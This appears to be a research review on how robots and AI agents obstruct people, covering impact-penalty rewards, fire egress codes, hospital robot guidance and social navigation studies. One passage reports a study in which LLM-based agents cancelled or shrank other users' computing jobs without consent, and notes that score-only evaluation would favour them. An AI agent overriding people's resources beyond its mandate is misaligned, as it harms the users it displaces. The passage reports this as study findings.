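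The agent includes the fifth person only at such a high coefficient because it averages over everyone. Including one more person out of five adds 0.2 to the average, which is worth one step at a coefficient of 5 and five steps at 25. In a real building, the person with access to the fewest rooms might well be a wheelchair user, and a robot that averages would include them last.

Caring more about one person can also make things worse for another. In a third example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path runs through a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone crosses it. An agent that cares a little about the owner walks around the garden. An agent that weights the owner's losses by 10 gives up 50 points to build a fence, purely out of concern for the owner, and this forces the remaining agent to take the long way too. The fence may be justified, but it still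 restricts that agent.

Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers did something similar in a game of tag. They were rewarded for how much choice a single fleeing player had, and learned to defend that player from pursuers more successfully than helpers trained on the player's own score. Holding off pursuers is the purpose of that game, but the reward doesn't distinguish pursuers from passers-by, so the same helpers would have a reason to hold off anyone who narrowed the player's choices.

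### One agent for each user

Disempower-Grid has a single assistant. If everyone has their own assistant, each person is also a bystander to everyone else's. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this situation with software agents based on five large language models. In 77 scenarios, users competed for something scarce, such as computing time or clinic appointments. The experiments compared teams of agents, one for each user, to a single coordinator that served everyone.

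The coordinator usually did better, even when the team's agents could message each other. These are the averages for Claude Opus 5:

| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with patients' details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

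In the computing-budget scenario, some agents took resources directly from other users. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 itself judged whether users had consented, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a designer who looked only at the group's total output would have favoured the agents that overrode people.

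The clinic shows the opposite risk, that agents will protect a bystander and leave someone with a greater need waiting. Its calendar was full, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone with a routine appointment, who is much like a bystander. When Opus 5's agents failed an urgent patient, they had usually booked a later day and left the routine appointment alone. Instructions that included a rule against passing urgent patients to alternatives raised the team's success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. A case counted as a success only if any displaced patient was rebooked, so the agents could move people without abandoning them.

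Separate agents can therefore work well together, but they may need a check built into whatever they share. When groups ordered food or booked trips together, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, the agent that placed the order had nearly always received the request but often hadn't read it yet. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a guard that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5's teams then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when rerun without the guard. A lift could impose a similar check on robots, but a visitor waiting outside it has no agent to send a message for them.

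## How do building and fire codes protect the way out, and how do they treat robots?

Building and fire codes protect everyone's option to get out of a building. An inspector checks doors, widths and floor space without having to estimate what the occupants want, and a clear exit serves both the person asleep in the room and a visitor who arrives tomorrow.

In the United States, two organisations write most of the rules. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the Life Safety Code (NFPA 101), and the International Code Council publishes the International Building Code and the International Fire Code. States and cities adopt these codes, often with changes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces a separate federal rule for workplaces, which appears in *Exit Routes and Emergency Planning* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations.

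The edition in force can be years older than the newest one. The 2027 International Codes were due in late 2026, according to the International Code Council's *2027 International Codes Add Provisions to Accelerate Off-Site Construction* (2026). The trade magazine Health Facilities Management reported that the 2027 Life Safety Code was still open to objections in March 2026. But the federal agency that runs Medicare uses the 2012 Life Safety Code, according to an amendment that NFPA opened for comment in 2026. A robot that arrives at an American hospital today may therefore have to comply with rules from 2012.

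### The parts of an exit route

The federal workplace rule defines an exit route as a continuous and unobstructed path from any point in a workplace to a place of safety. The route has three parts: the exit access, such as a corridor; the exit itself, such as a fire-resistant staircase; and the exit discharge, which leads from the bottom of the stairs to the street or open ground. Because the route can start anywhere, it includes the only door of an office. A robot parked in that doorway breaks the rule even if the person inside doesn't try to leave while it is there.

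A workplace normally needs at least two exit routes, as far apart as practical, so that people can use one if fire or smoke blocks the other. Large or crowded buildings may need more. A single route is enough only if everyone could get out safely, given the number of people and the size and layout of the building.

The exit access must be at least 28 inches (71 cm) wide at all points, and wide enough for the largest number of people allowed on the floor. Its capacity may not decrease toward the exit, where people from more rooms join the route. According to the amendment NFPA circulated, exit doors generally must be at least 36 inches (91 cm) wide in new buildings and 28 inches in existing ones. The 76 cm wide floor cleaner mentioned earlier would leave about 15 cm of a 36-inch doorway open.

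Codes also limit how far people have to walk, including along the "common path of egress travel". Campus Firezone's *Means of Egress*, which reprints a commentary by the International Code Council, describes this as the stretch a person has to walk before they have a choice of two routes. A robot that blocks this stretch cuts off everyone behind it, however many exits the building has.

Employees must be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times, without keys, tools or special knowledge. If a room holds more than 50 people or very flammable materials, the door has to swing outwards. Exit doors also can't have any device or alarm that could restrict their use in an emergency if it failed. The International Code Council's commentary gives a broader principle that every part of the exit route should be under the control of the person using it.

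That principle addresses dependence on a robot's consent. Pettit's door-keeper would not satisfy it, however well-meaning. A robot that moves out of the doorway whenever someone asks would not satisfy it either, because the person would have to know to ask and the robot would have to be working.

Finally, the route has to stay clear. Minnesota's version of the fire code (Minnesota Rules, *Section 1030, Maintenance of the Means of Egress*) requires exits to be "continuously maintained free from obstructions or impediments to full instant use". The 2015 Life Safety Code has almost the same wording, according to iDigHardware, a website about door hardware. Relative reachability and AUP largely excuse a parked robot that can drive away later, but this rule doesn't, because people must be able to use the exit instantly.

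The rule also applies regardless of how the obstruction got there. An earlier version, Minnesota Rules' *Section 1028, Maintenance of the Means of Egress* (2014), covers snow and ice along with "any material or matter" that would block the route. False imprisonment normally requires intent, but this rule does not, so a robot that breaks down in an exit obstructs it just as a snowdrift does.

Fire codes give older buildings some leniency about design but much less about clutter. The Ohio Administrative Code (2025) limits how far the fire code's exit requirements apply to existing buildings, but that limit doesn't cover the maintenance requirements. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *IFC Chapter 10 Means of Egress*, a fire official who finds a blocked aisle or exit that endangers people can stop an event until someone clears it.

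People often break these rules. J. J. Keller's *Are you meeting OSHA's exit route requirements?* (2024) lists obstructed routes among the three most common violations of the section on maintaining exits. It also reports that OSHA fined a national retail chain nearly $800,000 in 2023 for hazards that included obstructed exits.

### The fires behind the rules

The International Code Council's commentary gives four principles for a way out: people should have alternative routes, protection from fire and smoke along the way, enough room for everyone, and a clear path under their own control. It traces fires with many deaths, both early and recent, to a failure to meet at least one of these principles.

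In 1911, 146 people died in the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire in New York, where workers on the ninth floor found a stairway door locked. Two years later, NFPA set up a committee on safety to life, and its work grew into the Life Safety Code. In 1942, a revolving door jammed as people tried to escape a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston, and 492 died. Codes now require hinged doors near revolving ones. In 2003, a crush blocked the front entrance of the Station nightclub in Rhode Island during a fire that killed 100 people. NFPA then required sprinklers in more nightclubs and larger main entrances in new ones.

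### Why a building needs a spare exit

Canada publishes the reasoning behind its building rules as statements of intent. For one rule requiring a second way out, the National Research Council Canada says the aim is to limit the probability that people will have no alternative "in the event one route is blocked or obstructed in an emergency situation". The Council explains that the blocked route would delay people on their way to a safe place, and they could be injured as a result.

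A National Research Council Canada statement on bedrooms addresses the risk that every route out is blocked and someone is trapped inside. Another of the council's statements covers obstructed routes that can delay emergency responders on their way in, which delays the evacuation further. These statements appear under the objective "Safety in Use", so Canada treats a blocked way out as a safety problem in its own right.

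This is the argument for options as insurance, applied to exits. Suppose each exit has a 1% chance of being unusable in an emergency, and exits fail independently. People are then trapped in 1 emergency in 100 if a building has one exit, and in 1 in 10,000 if it has two. A robot that parks in front of one of the two exits raises the risk a hundredfold, back to 1 in 100, although on an ordinary day people just use the other door.

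The codes require exits to be far apart because a single event, such as a fire between them, can block both. If half of one exit's failures also block the other, the second exit only halves the risk of having no way out. Robots could add another shared cause of failure, because a software fault or a lost network connection might stop several of them at once in different doorways.

The same reasoning changes the "reasonable alternative" criterion suggested by *Bird v Jones*. That criterion would let a robot block one of two exits, because the person could still use the other. Egress rules don't allow this, because the second exit is there in case of fire, not to compensate for the robot. For exits, then, a robot has to keep every required route clear.

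### Rules that apply before anything goes wrong

Egress rules regulate the risk of a blocked exit, even if there is no fire and nobody is harmed. The federal workplace rule forbids anyone to place materials or equipment in an exit route "either permanently or temporarily", so an employer can't defend a blocked exit by showing that nobody needed it.

The rules also cover people who can't leave by themselves. According to the International Code Council's commentary, a wheelchair user on an upper floor would typically go to an exit staircase during a fire and wait there for help, even if they came up by lift. Codes therefore provide for areas of refuge, where people who can't use the stairs can wait and fire crews know to look for them. A robot parked in one could leave a wheelchair user with nowhere to wait, even if it doesn't block the stairs.

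Someone running a building can't trade these protections for convenience. Blocking a required exit is illegal no matter how many deliveries it speeds up, but an impact penalty would let a robot block one if the reward for faster deliveries were large enough.

Code writers do make trade-offs, such as allowing some buildings to have a single exit. FireRescue1's *States weigh housing cost cuts against fire safety concerns* (2026) reports that US states are easing rules on stairwells, electrical systems and fire safety to make housing cheaper, which worries firefighters and code experts. But legislators and code committees make these decisions in advance, for whole classes of buildings, and people can object to them, whereas a robot with a penalty weight would make its own decision each time it reached a doorway.

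### When a code allows something in the way

Several exceptions let a building delay people or lock them in. Under a delayed-egress system, a door stays shut for a short time after someone tries to leave, usually to deter theft or to keep people out of a sensitive area. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *How egress is planned using NFPA 101*, which covers the 2018 edition, advises designers to avoid these systems where they can. The fire alarm and sprinkler systems must switch off the delay.

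Other electronic locks must meet similar conditions. If a motion sensor releases the door, there must also be a push button within 60 inches (1.5 metres). A lock between a lift lobby and the exit corridor requires sprinklers, a fire alarm that releases it, and a two-way link to trained staff who are always on duty. If the power fails, people must be able to push a powered door open by hand with no more than a set force.

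The workplace rule in the eCFR allows staff to lock people in only in mental, penal or correctional facilities, and only if supervisors are continuously on duty and there is a plan for getting people out in an emergency. People in these facilities depend on someone else's consent to leave, so the rule requires that someone always be there to give it.

These exceptions rely on a system or a person to open the way in time, and either can fail. According to a proposal submitted to NFPA in 2021 to amend the Life Safety Code's hospital chapter, many healthcare facilities don't regularly inspect their special locks.

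A robot that stands in an exit and moves when the alarm sounds has a weaker case for the same treatment than an electric lock does. Designers can build a lock that releases when it loses power, but a robot that loses power in a doorway stays there and may be too heavy to push aside.

### Computers on wheels

The exception closest to the robot's case concerns wheeled equipment in hospital corridors. Under *Means of Egress* (2016), from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, staff may keep a computer on wheels in a corridor only while it is in use, and may not leave it there to charge. They should remove it when they finish with it, and the hospital's fire plan should include moving any that remain.

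The Joint Commission stops treating equipment as "in use" once nobody has used or moved it for 30 minutes. The Life Safety Code sets no such limit. Thirty minutes is a long time for an exit to be blocked in a fire, so the allowance makes sense only if someone nearby can move the equipment quickly.

It suits robots badly for that reason. A nurse using a computer is standing next to it and can wheel it away when the alarm sounds, while a delivery robot usually travels alone. Read literally, the time limit would also allow a robot to stay in the corridor all day if it moved forward a little every 29 minutes.

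### Weapons detectors as a precedent

Hospitals have recently had to fit walk-through weapons detectors into their exit routes, and the amendment that NFPA circulated in 2026 concerns these machines. Leah Hummel of the American Society for Healthcare Engineering, who wrote it, notes that the Life Safety Code is "silent on this issue" and that local authorities have reached inconsistent conclusions. Some have called the detectors obstructions.

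Hummel proposed allowing a detector if its opening is at least as wide as the minimum exit door. People have to go through a door of that width, so a second opening of the same width shouldn't slow them down. The proposal also mentions turnstiles, which the code already allows with a clear width of only 16.5 inches (42 cm), as long as their barriers swing freely in an emergency.

In June 2026, a task force that interprets NFPA's codes for healthcare reached a similar conclusion without waiting for an amendment. Health Facilities Management's *Healthcare Interpretations Task Force issues three new NFPA 101 interpretations* (2026) reports that hospitals may install detectors if the opening is as wide as a door has to be, the exits can still handle everyone in the building, and the floor has no step higher than a door threshold. If the detector is portable, the fire plan must ensure it doesn't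 obstruct an evacuation.

A robot could meet the same conditions only in a fairly wide space, because it is solid and has to leave the full width clear beside it, whereas people can walk through the gap in a detector's frame.

Hummel also argued against requiring detectors to be portable, because staff would have to spend time moving them during an emergency and a detector being moved can get in people's way. A robot that drives away by itself saves staff that time, but it still has to cross a corridor full of people trying to leave.

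Codes have accepted other new objects on similar terms. The National Insulation Association's *A Guide to Changes in the 2024 Edition of NFPA 101* says the 2024 Life Safety Code permits sleeping pods and prefabricated rooms inside buildings if they don't obstruct the required exits. Health Facilities Management reports that the International Codes now allow control vestibules, small lobbies that manage security or airflow, in exit routes where there is a security, environmental or clinical need. Codes are permitting more of these obstacles, and may well come to permit hospital robots too.

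### California's guidance on hospital robots

Some hospitals already run large robot fleets. Cleveland Clinic has more than eighty automated vehicles, which make about 4,800 cart movements a day on its main campus, or one every 18 seconds on average, according to FM Business Daily's *Why facility managers could become healthcare's early adopters of the robotics revolution* (2025). In Los Angeles, Cedars-Sinai has nearly thirty robots, which move 20 tonnes of materials through its corridors each day.

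In September 2020, California's hospital building regulator, OSHPD, published guidance on such fleets, *Automated Guided Vehicle Systems (AGVS)*, also called Policy Intent Notice 69. The notice addresses a gap in the state's building standards, which had no provisions for robots that share exits and lifts with people. The carts it covers are typically 36 inches wide and can weigh more than 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms) when loaded. They open doors and call lifts automatically.

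A hospital that wants such robots has to get approval for them as an alternative to what the building code prescribes. It submits a plan showing how the robots will operate, and the local fire authority has to approve the fire safety side. These are the main conditions that affect people's way out:

| Situation | What the hospital has to provide for |
|---|---|
| Between trips | No parking, charging or waiting in exit corridors or their alcoves |
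| Travelling along a corridor | The minimum exit width stays available |
| Going through an exit doorway | The cart takes up no more than half of the required opening and doesn't stop the doors closing fully |
| Stopping at a fire door that has closed | A clear zone in front of the door at least as wide as the minimum corridor, after which the robot goes to a holding room |
| During a fire alarm | The robot stops briefly, then goes to a safe home base without crossing other traffic |
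| In a lift during an emergency recall | The robot doesn't interfere with the recall, and the plan covers what it does on arrival |
| When the cart's contents are on fire | The robot stops travelling |

The ban on parking resolves the original doorway case. It prohibits any "moderate/long term" use of the corridor, including waiting for the next job, which makes it stricter than the 30-minute interpretation for computers on wheels.

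The limit of half a doorway applies even while the robot is moving, so someone can get past it at any moment. A 36-inch cart meets this limit only if the required opening is at least 72 inches (1.83 metres) wide, which is why OSHPD recommends doors in pairs. The same cart would fill a single 36-inch exit doorway. The robot should also check that its path is clear before it enters.

The corridor condition is harder to apply. The Kansas Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Corridors* gives minimum clear widths of 8 feet in new healthcare buildings and 4 feet in existing ones, "with absolutely no obstructions". A 36-inch cart leaves 5 feet free in the wider corridor and 1 foot (30 cm) in the narrower one. Read literally, the requirement would bar both robots and porters with trolleys from corridors of the minimum width, so regulators presumably accept a cart that keeps moving. OSHPD asks hospitals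 to keep robots out of public and patient-care corridors as far as possible and to state how much clearance will remain beside each robot.

### What the robots do when the alarm sounds

Hospital corridors have fire doors that close automatically to hold back smoke. A robot standing in one of these doorways blocks people's way and keeps the door open, so smoke can spread to people on the other side. To let a robot finish crossing, OSHPD lets hospitals delay closing the doors for up to 10 seconds after a detector senses smoke. It may allow 20 seconds if the hospital places its smoke detectors closer together.

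Once the fire doors have closed, the robot mustn't open them where a detector has gone off. It has to leave people enough room to reach the doors and then go to a holding room on its own side of them. In practice, a hospital would need a holding room in each area between fire doors that robots travel through.

A robot that has stopped is passively safe, but under OSHPD's guidance it still has to get out of the way.

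The exception is a cart whose contents are burning, which has to stop because driving on would carry the fire with it. OSHPD doesn't specify where it should stop. A burning cart in the middle of the only corridor would be a serious obstruction, though moving it might be worse.

Lifts raise a similar conflict. During a recall, the lift goes to a set floor so that firefighters can take control of it. If a robot stays inside, it takes up space they may need, and if it gets out, it may be in the lobby when they arrive. OSHPD leaves the choice to the hospital's plan and the local fire authority.

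### Where the guidance is weak

None of the conditions deals with a robot that breaks down. The guidance covers parking, charging and responding to alarms, all of which require a working robot. But a dead battery or a lost map could leave a 450-kilogram cart in a doorway. A hospital would then need staff who can move it, or a cart with wheels that release by hand.

Enforcement is also divided. OSHPD reviews the plan because installing robots involves building work, but notes that it has no authority over how a hospital operates and maintains them afterwards. Other authorities have to notice later problems, such as robots queuing in a corridor.

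The guidance also treats two kinds of robot alike. Timmins (2023), in *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals*, a webinar for the same regulator, distinguishes automated guided vehicles, which follow a fixed route marked by magnets or tape, from autonomous mobile robots, which find their own way. An inspector can walk a fixed route and measure the clearance at every point. A robot that chooses its own route may detour or wait somewhere the hospital's plan doesn't cover, so the plan would have to limit where the robot can go.

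California appears not to have revised the notice since 2020. Timmins, the regulator's chief fire and life safety officer, was still directing hospitals to it in a June 2023 webinar. The webinar updated some references to the building and fire codes, including the one on battery rooms, but kept the main conditions on parking, doorways and alarms.

### Standards for the robots themselves

Building rules apply to whoever owns or runs the building. Other standards apply to the machines, including ISO 13482 for personal care robots, UL 3300 for service and consumer robots, and ANSI/ITSDF B56.5 for driverless industrial vehicles. Of these, OSHPD mentions only B56.5, and suggests that hospitals use the applicable parts as a guide when preparing their applications. The requirements for exit widths come from the building and fire codes.

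The design manual of the VA, the US department that runs hospitals for veterans, similarly requires guided vehicles to comply with B56.5 and with the building, fire and lift codes. When the VA wrote the manual, autonomous mobile robots had no published standard of their own, though one called R15.08 was in preparation. Neither OSHPD nor the VA relies on any limits these robot standards may place on blocking exits.

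A product standard alone could not keep robots from obstructing exits, because whether a robot obstructs an exit also depends on the building. The manufacturer can certify that a cart is 36 inches wide and responds to an alarm signal, but doesn't know whether a customer will run it in an 8-foot-wide corridor or a 4-foot-wide one. A standard could require the robot to accept a map of places where it must not stop, but the hospital would still have to draw the map correctly.

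### Naming one option or counting them all

Egress codes protect a few specific options almost absolutely. The International Fire Code protects access to fire extinguishers as well as the way out, as iDigHardware points out. Impact measures cover every option in the designer's model without singling any out, so a robot can still remove one if the gain in something else is large enough.

Naming an option to protect helps most when people rarely need that option. Suppose a person's only goal is to get outside, walking time doesn't count, and each exit has an independent 1% chance of failing. In Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, the person's capability is 0.9999 with two exits and 0.99 with one. With an exponent of 2, a robot that blocks one exit lowers their power by about 0.03 bits, compared with 0.39 bits for closing the way to the kitchen in the earlier example. A robot relying on these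 numbers would block the fire exit before the route to the kitchen. If its model left out fires, blocking the exit would not lower the person's measured power at all.

A designer could correct this by giving exits a much larger weight, but that amounts to identifying them explicitly. Someone would also have to decide how large the weight should be, whereas an inspector needs only a tape measure and a list of required exits. Limits in centimetres and seconds would be easier than a weight to turn into a test for robots.

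A general measure can also score fire doors wrongly. In a fire, a closed door keeps smoke out of the escape route. But propping it open makes places on the other side easier to reach, so a measure of reachability would tend to score the open door higher. The closed door would score higher only if the robot's model included how smoke spreads.

The codes protect more options than the few they list, because people usually enter and leave a room the same way. In the doorway example, clearing the exit also restores the person's access to the kitchen, the washroom and the stairs. Because the codes specify what people must be able to do, whatever might obstruct them, they covered robots even before robots were used in corridors.

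But these codes leave out many things that people need inside a building. A robot that occupies the only working lift may strand a wheelchair user for an hour without blocking any required exit. A robot that stands in front of the fridge holding a diabetic's insulin breaks no egress rule if there is plenty of room to walk past. A general measure of people's options could count both losses, as long as the designer's list of goals included using the lift and getting the insulin.

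## How do robots keep out of people's way?

Building codes rule out some places for a robot to stop, but the robot has to choose among the rest. Amazon's Astro, a household robot that stands below knee height, chooses a spot several times a day because it waits near people when idle. Early users who disliked where it parked mostly complained that it was in the way. In *Where can I park my robot?*, Glas and Smart take this to mean that the robot blocked a walking path, and they describe a method for avoiding this.

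The method needs only the floor map that the robot already uses to get around. A program draws the line that runs midway between the obstacles on either side, along the middle of each hallway and through each room, and treats it as the likely walking path. It trims off short branches that lead into corners, where people seldom walk. At each point on the line, it compares the width of the gap with two thresholds:

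blocking threshold = robot width + person width

open threshold = robot width + 2 × person width

"Person width" is the narrowest space a person can comfortably pass through. If the gap is narrower than the blocking threshold, nobody can get past wherever the robot stands, so the whole gap scores 0 as a parking place. If the gap is at least as wide as the open threshold, there is always room on one side, so the whole gap scores 1. If the width is between the two thresholds, a person can pass only if the robot keeps close to a wall. The middle of the gap scores 0 and the edges 0.25, which marks the edges as allowed but not preferred.

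Unlike attainable utility preservation, this method gives the robot no credit for being able to drive away later. It also works without information about where anyone wants to go. But it protects every gap equally, wherever the gap leads, and doesn't check whether there is another way round.

### The study of 34 homes

Glas and Smart tested the method on floor maps from 34 Amazon employees who had lived with Astro for at least two weeks. Fourteen of them were volunteers from the Astro project itself. They coloured in the good and bad parking spots on their own maps, which covered 269 rooms and other areas. The researchers then tried person widths from 25 to 70 centimetres and found that 45 centimetres gave the best overall fit:

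| Measure | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the owner's preferences across the whole map | 44.3% | 63.7% |
| Owner's rating of the spot chosen in each room | 31.2% | 55.7% |
| Agreement on whether a room has an acceptable spot | 77.2% | 80.1% |

Glas and Smart report that the model captures 74% of user preferences, meaning that its average rating was 74% of the way from the random score to the best possible score. Even perfect choices would have averaged only 64.2%, because many rooms had no good spot at all. Glas and Smart chose the best person width using the same homes they scored the model on, so it might do somewhat worse in new homes. The owners also gave their preferences by colouring in a map, and might feel differently about a robot beside the sofa when they wanted to sit down.

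A more serious limitation for safety is that the walking paths leave out entrances, such as doors and stairways, and places people go within a room, such as chairs and appliances. In a large room, the model could give its top score to a spot directly in front of the fridge or a closed front door.

### One corridor, two people

The thresholds also show how much depends on whose width the designer uses. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide parks in a corridor 1.2 metres wide:

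| Person | Width needed | Blocking threshold | Open threshold | Can they pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.5 m | 1.1 m | 1.6 m | Yes, if the robot is within 10 cm of a wall |
| Wheelchair user | 0.9 m | 1.5 m | 2.4 m | No |

A robot touching the wall leaves 0.6 metres, which is enough for the walker to get past. In the middle of the corridor it leaves 0.3 metres on each side, which is too little for the walker. The wheelchair user can't get past wherever the robot stands.

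With the 45-centimetre setting that suited the Amazon households, the robot would be allowed to park along the edges of this corridor. A 90-centimetre setting would keep it out of the corridor altogether. But wide settings also rule out spots that people are happy with. At 70 centimetres, the model's results matched the Amazon owners' judgments about which rooms had an acceptable spot only 59% of the time, which was worse than having no model. In a home, the designer can set the width to suit whoever lives there. In a public building, nobody can predict who will come along next, so the robot needs a setting wide enough for a wheelchair user, much as building codes set minimum widths for everyone.

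### Robots that freeze

Keeping out of people's way is harder for a moving robot, because people react to it. Researchers who study this problem call their field social navigation, or socially aware navigation. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) lists four properties of a socially aware robot. It detects people and puts their safety first, tries not to disturb or confuse them, shows where it intends to go, and resolves conflicts in a social way, even if this sets back its own task somewhat. Most research has dealt with the first three. The fourth matters most for not obstructing people, but it requires the robot to work out what they intend, which is difficult.

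Caution can make obstruction worse. If a robot predicts that the people around it could walk anywhere in the space ahead, it judges no move safe and stops. Trautman and Krause described this "freezing robot" problem in 2010. In *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), Zhou, Hunt and Bode say that stopping remains the industry's default around crowds. They point out that stopping may be safe for one robot, but several frozen robots in a narrow corridor obstruct people trying to get out.

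Some newer systems do keep moving. The robot in *HiCrowd* (2026) crossed a busy science museum 20 times, often with about ten people to get around, and its developers saw no significant freezing. However, it drove itself only while a supervisor held its handle, and visitors may make way more readily for a robot accompanied by a person. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) cautions that developers often demonstrate robots in dense crowds without reporting tests at controlled densities, so it is unclear whether the robots would cope with denser crowds than their developers planned for.

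A robot can also avoid freezing by relying on people to get out of its way. It then makes good progress, but the people around it lose time.

### Rewarding a robot for other people's empowerment

Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by rewarding a robot for the empowerment of the people near it, meaning their influence over what happens next. Their reward was

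0.75 × people's empowerment + 0.25 × task reward

The task reward was 1 for reaching the goal, with penalties for hitting people or coming within 20 centimetres of them. Neural networks estimated each person's empowerment from a map centred on that person, which showed where others were and how fast they were moving.

The researchers trained the robot in a simulator with five pedestrians. They compared it with SARL, an existing system that learns from task rewards without the empowerment term, and with a robot that the pedestrians couldn't see:

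| Robot | Robot's travel time | People's travel time | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARL | 10.6 s | 10.7 s | 0.41 m |
| Rewarded for people's empowerment | 10.9 s | 9.1 s | 0.43 m |
| Invisible to people | 11.5 s | 9.1 s | 0.85 m |

With the empowerment reward, people reached their goals as quickly as when they couldn't see the robot. SARL slowed them down by 1.6 seconds because it had learned that they would avoid it. Giving way slowed the empowerment robot by only 0.3 seconds. In one example, it waited for three people to pass, and all five people had reached their goals by the time it reached its own, compared with only two when SARL reached its goal.

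Thirty volunteers then each steered one of the pedestrians in an interactive simulator and rated how socially the robots behaved. They rated the empowerment robot highest.

These results show that the reward can stop a robot from pushing through a crowd on an open floor, but not that it would keep a doorway clear. The simulation computes empowerment only one step ahead, so a robot in the only doorway would hardly change the empowerment of someone on the far side of the room. The maps include moving neighbours but no walls or furniture, and van der Heiden and colleagues leave the effect of stationary objects to future work. The simulated pedestrians also follow a fixed rule for avoiding collisions, while real people change their habits when they meet the same robot again.

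### Who goes first?

At a doorway, the habits people form can decide who gives way. *AToM* (2025) describes a robot that updates its predictions about a person over repeated meetings. Ten people each met it at a doorway 20 times. One always went first after the fifth meeting. Another went first for a while, but decided to give way after the fifteenth. The robot moved more efficiently whenever the person was consistent, whether they went first or gave way, and it never hit anyone.

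In corridors, the main question is how early and how far a robot should move aside. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Pacchierotti and colleagues, in which robots that passed too close made people uncomfortable, while very wide detours looked inefficient.

Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026), in *Look Further*, tested a delivery robot 65 centimetres wide in a mock hallway 1.6 metres wide, the minimum for a corridor with flats on both sides. Forty-two employees of Woven by Toyota, the company developing the robot, walked towards it. In some trials the robot kept a steady speed. In others it slowed down or stopped when they came within 1.2 metres, or moved from the centre towards the wall when they were still 8 metres away. Participants rated moving aside early as safer and smoother than all three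 alternatives, and as more polite than slowing or keeping a steady speed. At a blind corner, where the robot couldn't see people coming, no behaviour was clearly better.

The early lane change did not get people to the end of the hallway significantly faster, which the researchers could check directly because they had measured each person's normal walking speed beforehand. In the trials without a lane change, the robot left 0.7 metres of walking space, enough for a broad-shouldered man but not for the wheelchair user in the earlier example. A robot touching the wall would leave 0.95 metres, so the wheelchair user could pass only if the robot stayed within 5 centimetres of the wall.

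Lifts raise the question of turns, because a robot and a person may not fit in one together. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, Robot! Don't Cut in Line*, had 30 people wait for a lift that could take either them or a delivery robot. The same people also played customers, who sat in an office and watched the robot's behaviour on an app. They answered on seven-point scales, where higher was better:

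| Rating | Robot cuts in | Robot yields | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders: how quick the wait felt | 3.07 | 4.94 | 5.51 |
| Bystanders: acceptance of the robot | 4.10 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Customers: acceptance of the robot | 5.69 | 5.59 | 5.79 |

Bystanders objected when the robot jumped the queue, but customers accepted it about equally whatever it did. A company that surveyed only its customers would have little reason to stop its robots from cutting in.

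Kim and colleagues conclude that bystanders don't need a robot to yield, as long as it respects the queue. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because in the first-come-first-served trials the person always arrived before the robot and so boarded first, just as when the robot yielded. No participant saw a robot board first after arriving first.

A robot that queues politely for a lift can still make people wait longer, because each of its trips occupies the lift for a while. In the hospital simulated in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, the longest average wait in any scenario was 3.84 minutes when only porters used the lifts and 6.55 minutes when robots shared them.

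### What the usual metrics miss

The robot parked in the sleeper's doorway scores well on distance, comfort and time to goal, which are the most common metrics.

Even when people are awake and moving, a robot's distance from them is a poor measure of whether it is in their way. In van der Heiden and colleagues' simulations, the distances that SARL and the empowerment robot kept from people differed by just 2 centimetres, but only SARL delayed people.

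Wenzel and Probst, whose simulations gave the same distance scores whichever side did the dodging, propose a way to tell which side gave way. They start with the conflict potential at each moment:

conflict potential = max(0, 1 − predicted closest distance / sum of the two radii)

The predicted closest distance is how near the centres of the robot and the person would come if both kept their present speed and direction. The potential is 1 on a direct collision course and 0 if they would miss each other. The intensity of the conflict is the potential added up over time, so resolving a conflict early lowers the intensity. Each party's responsibility is the share of the initial potential that its own changes of course or speed removed. When the simulated robot held its course, its responsibility was 0 and the person's was 1. When both gave way, each had a responsibility of 0.5.

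This metric would identify a robot that leaves all the dodging to other people. But it would give the same responsibility scores whether a person took one step sideways or turned back because the robot had filled the doorway. It also counts only people who get onto a collision course with the robot, so it misses someone who sees the robot from across the room and doesn't try to leave.

Measuring people's travel time is more direct, as long as there is a comparison without the robot. Van der Heiden and colleagues' invisible robot and Shiba and colleagues' walking-speed test both provide one. But an average that includes only people who finish the journey can leave out the worst cases. A wheelchair user who gives up has no arrival time, and a researcher who drops that trial makes the robot look better.

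*A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (2025) examined 85 papers published since 2020 and found no agreed standard for measuring how robots navigate around people. Many researchers use questionnaires to check their numerical metrics. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), people who had passed a robot in a hallway rated its movement, smoothness, distance and speed. A person could rate all four highly even if they had to squeeze against the wall.

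Numerical metrics don't predict such ratings very well either. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025), measures of how often a robot intruded on people's personal space had correlations of −0.18 to −0.32 with human scores, so each accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation. A metric trained on human scores did much better. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) looks for the set of numerical metrics that best matches survey answers. Both projects try to predict people's opinions of the robot, which makes sense for comfort but works for obstruction only if people's annoyance reflects the options they lose.

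### Does annoyance track lost options?

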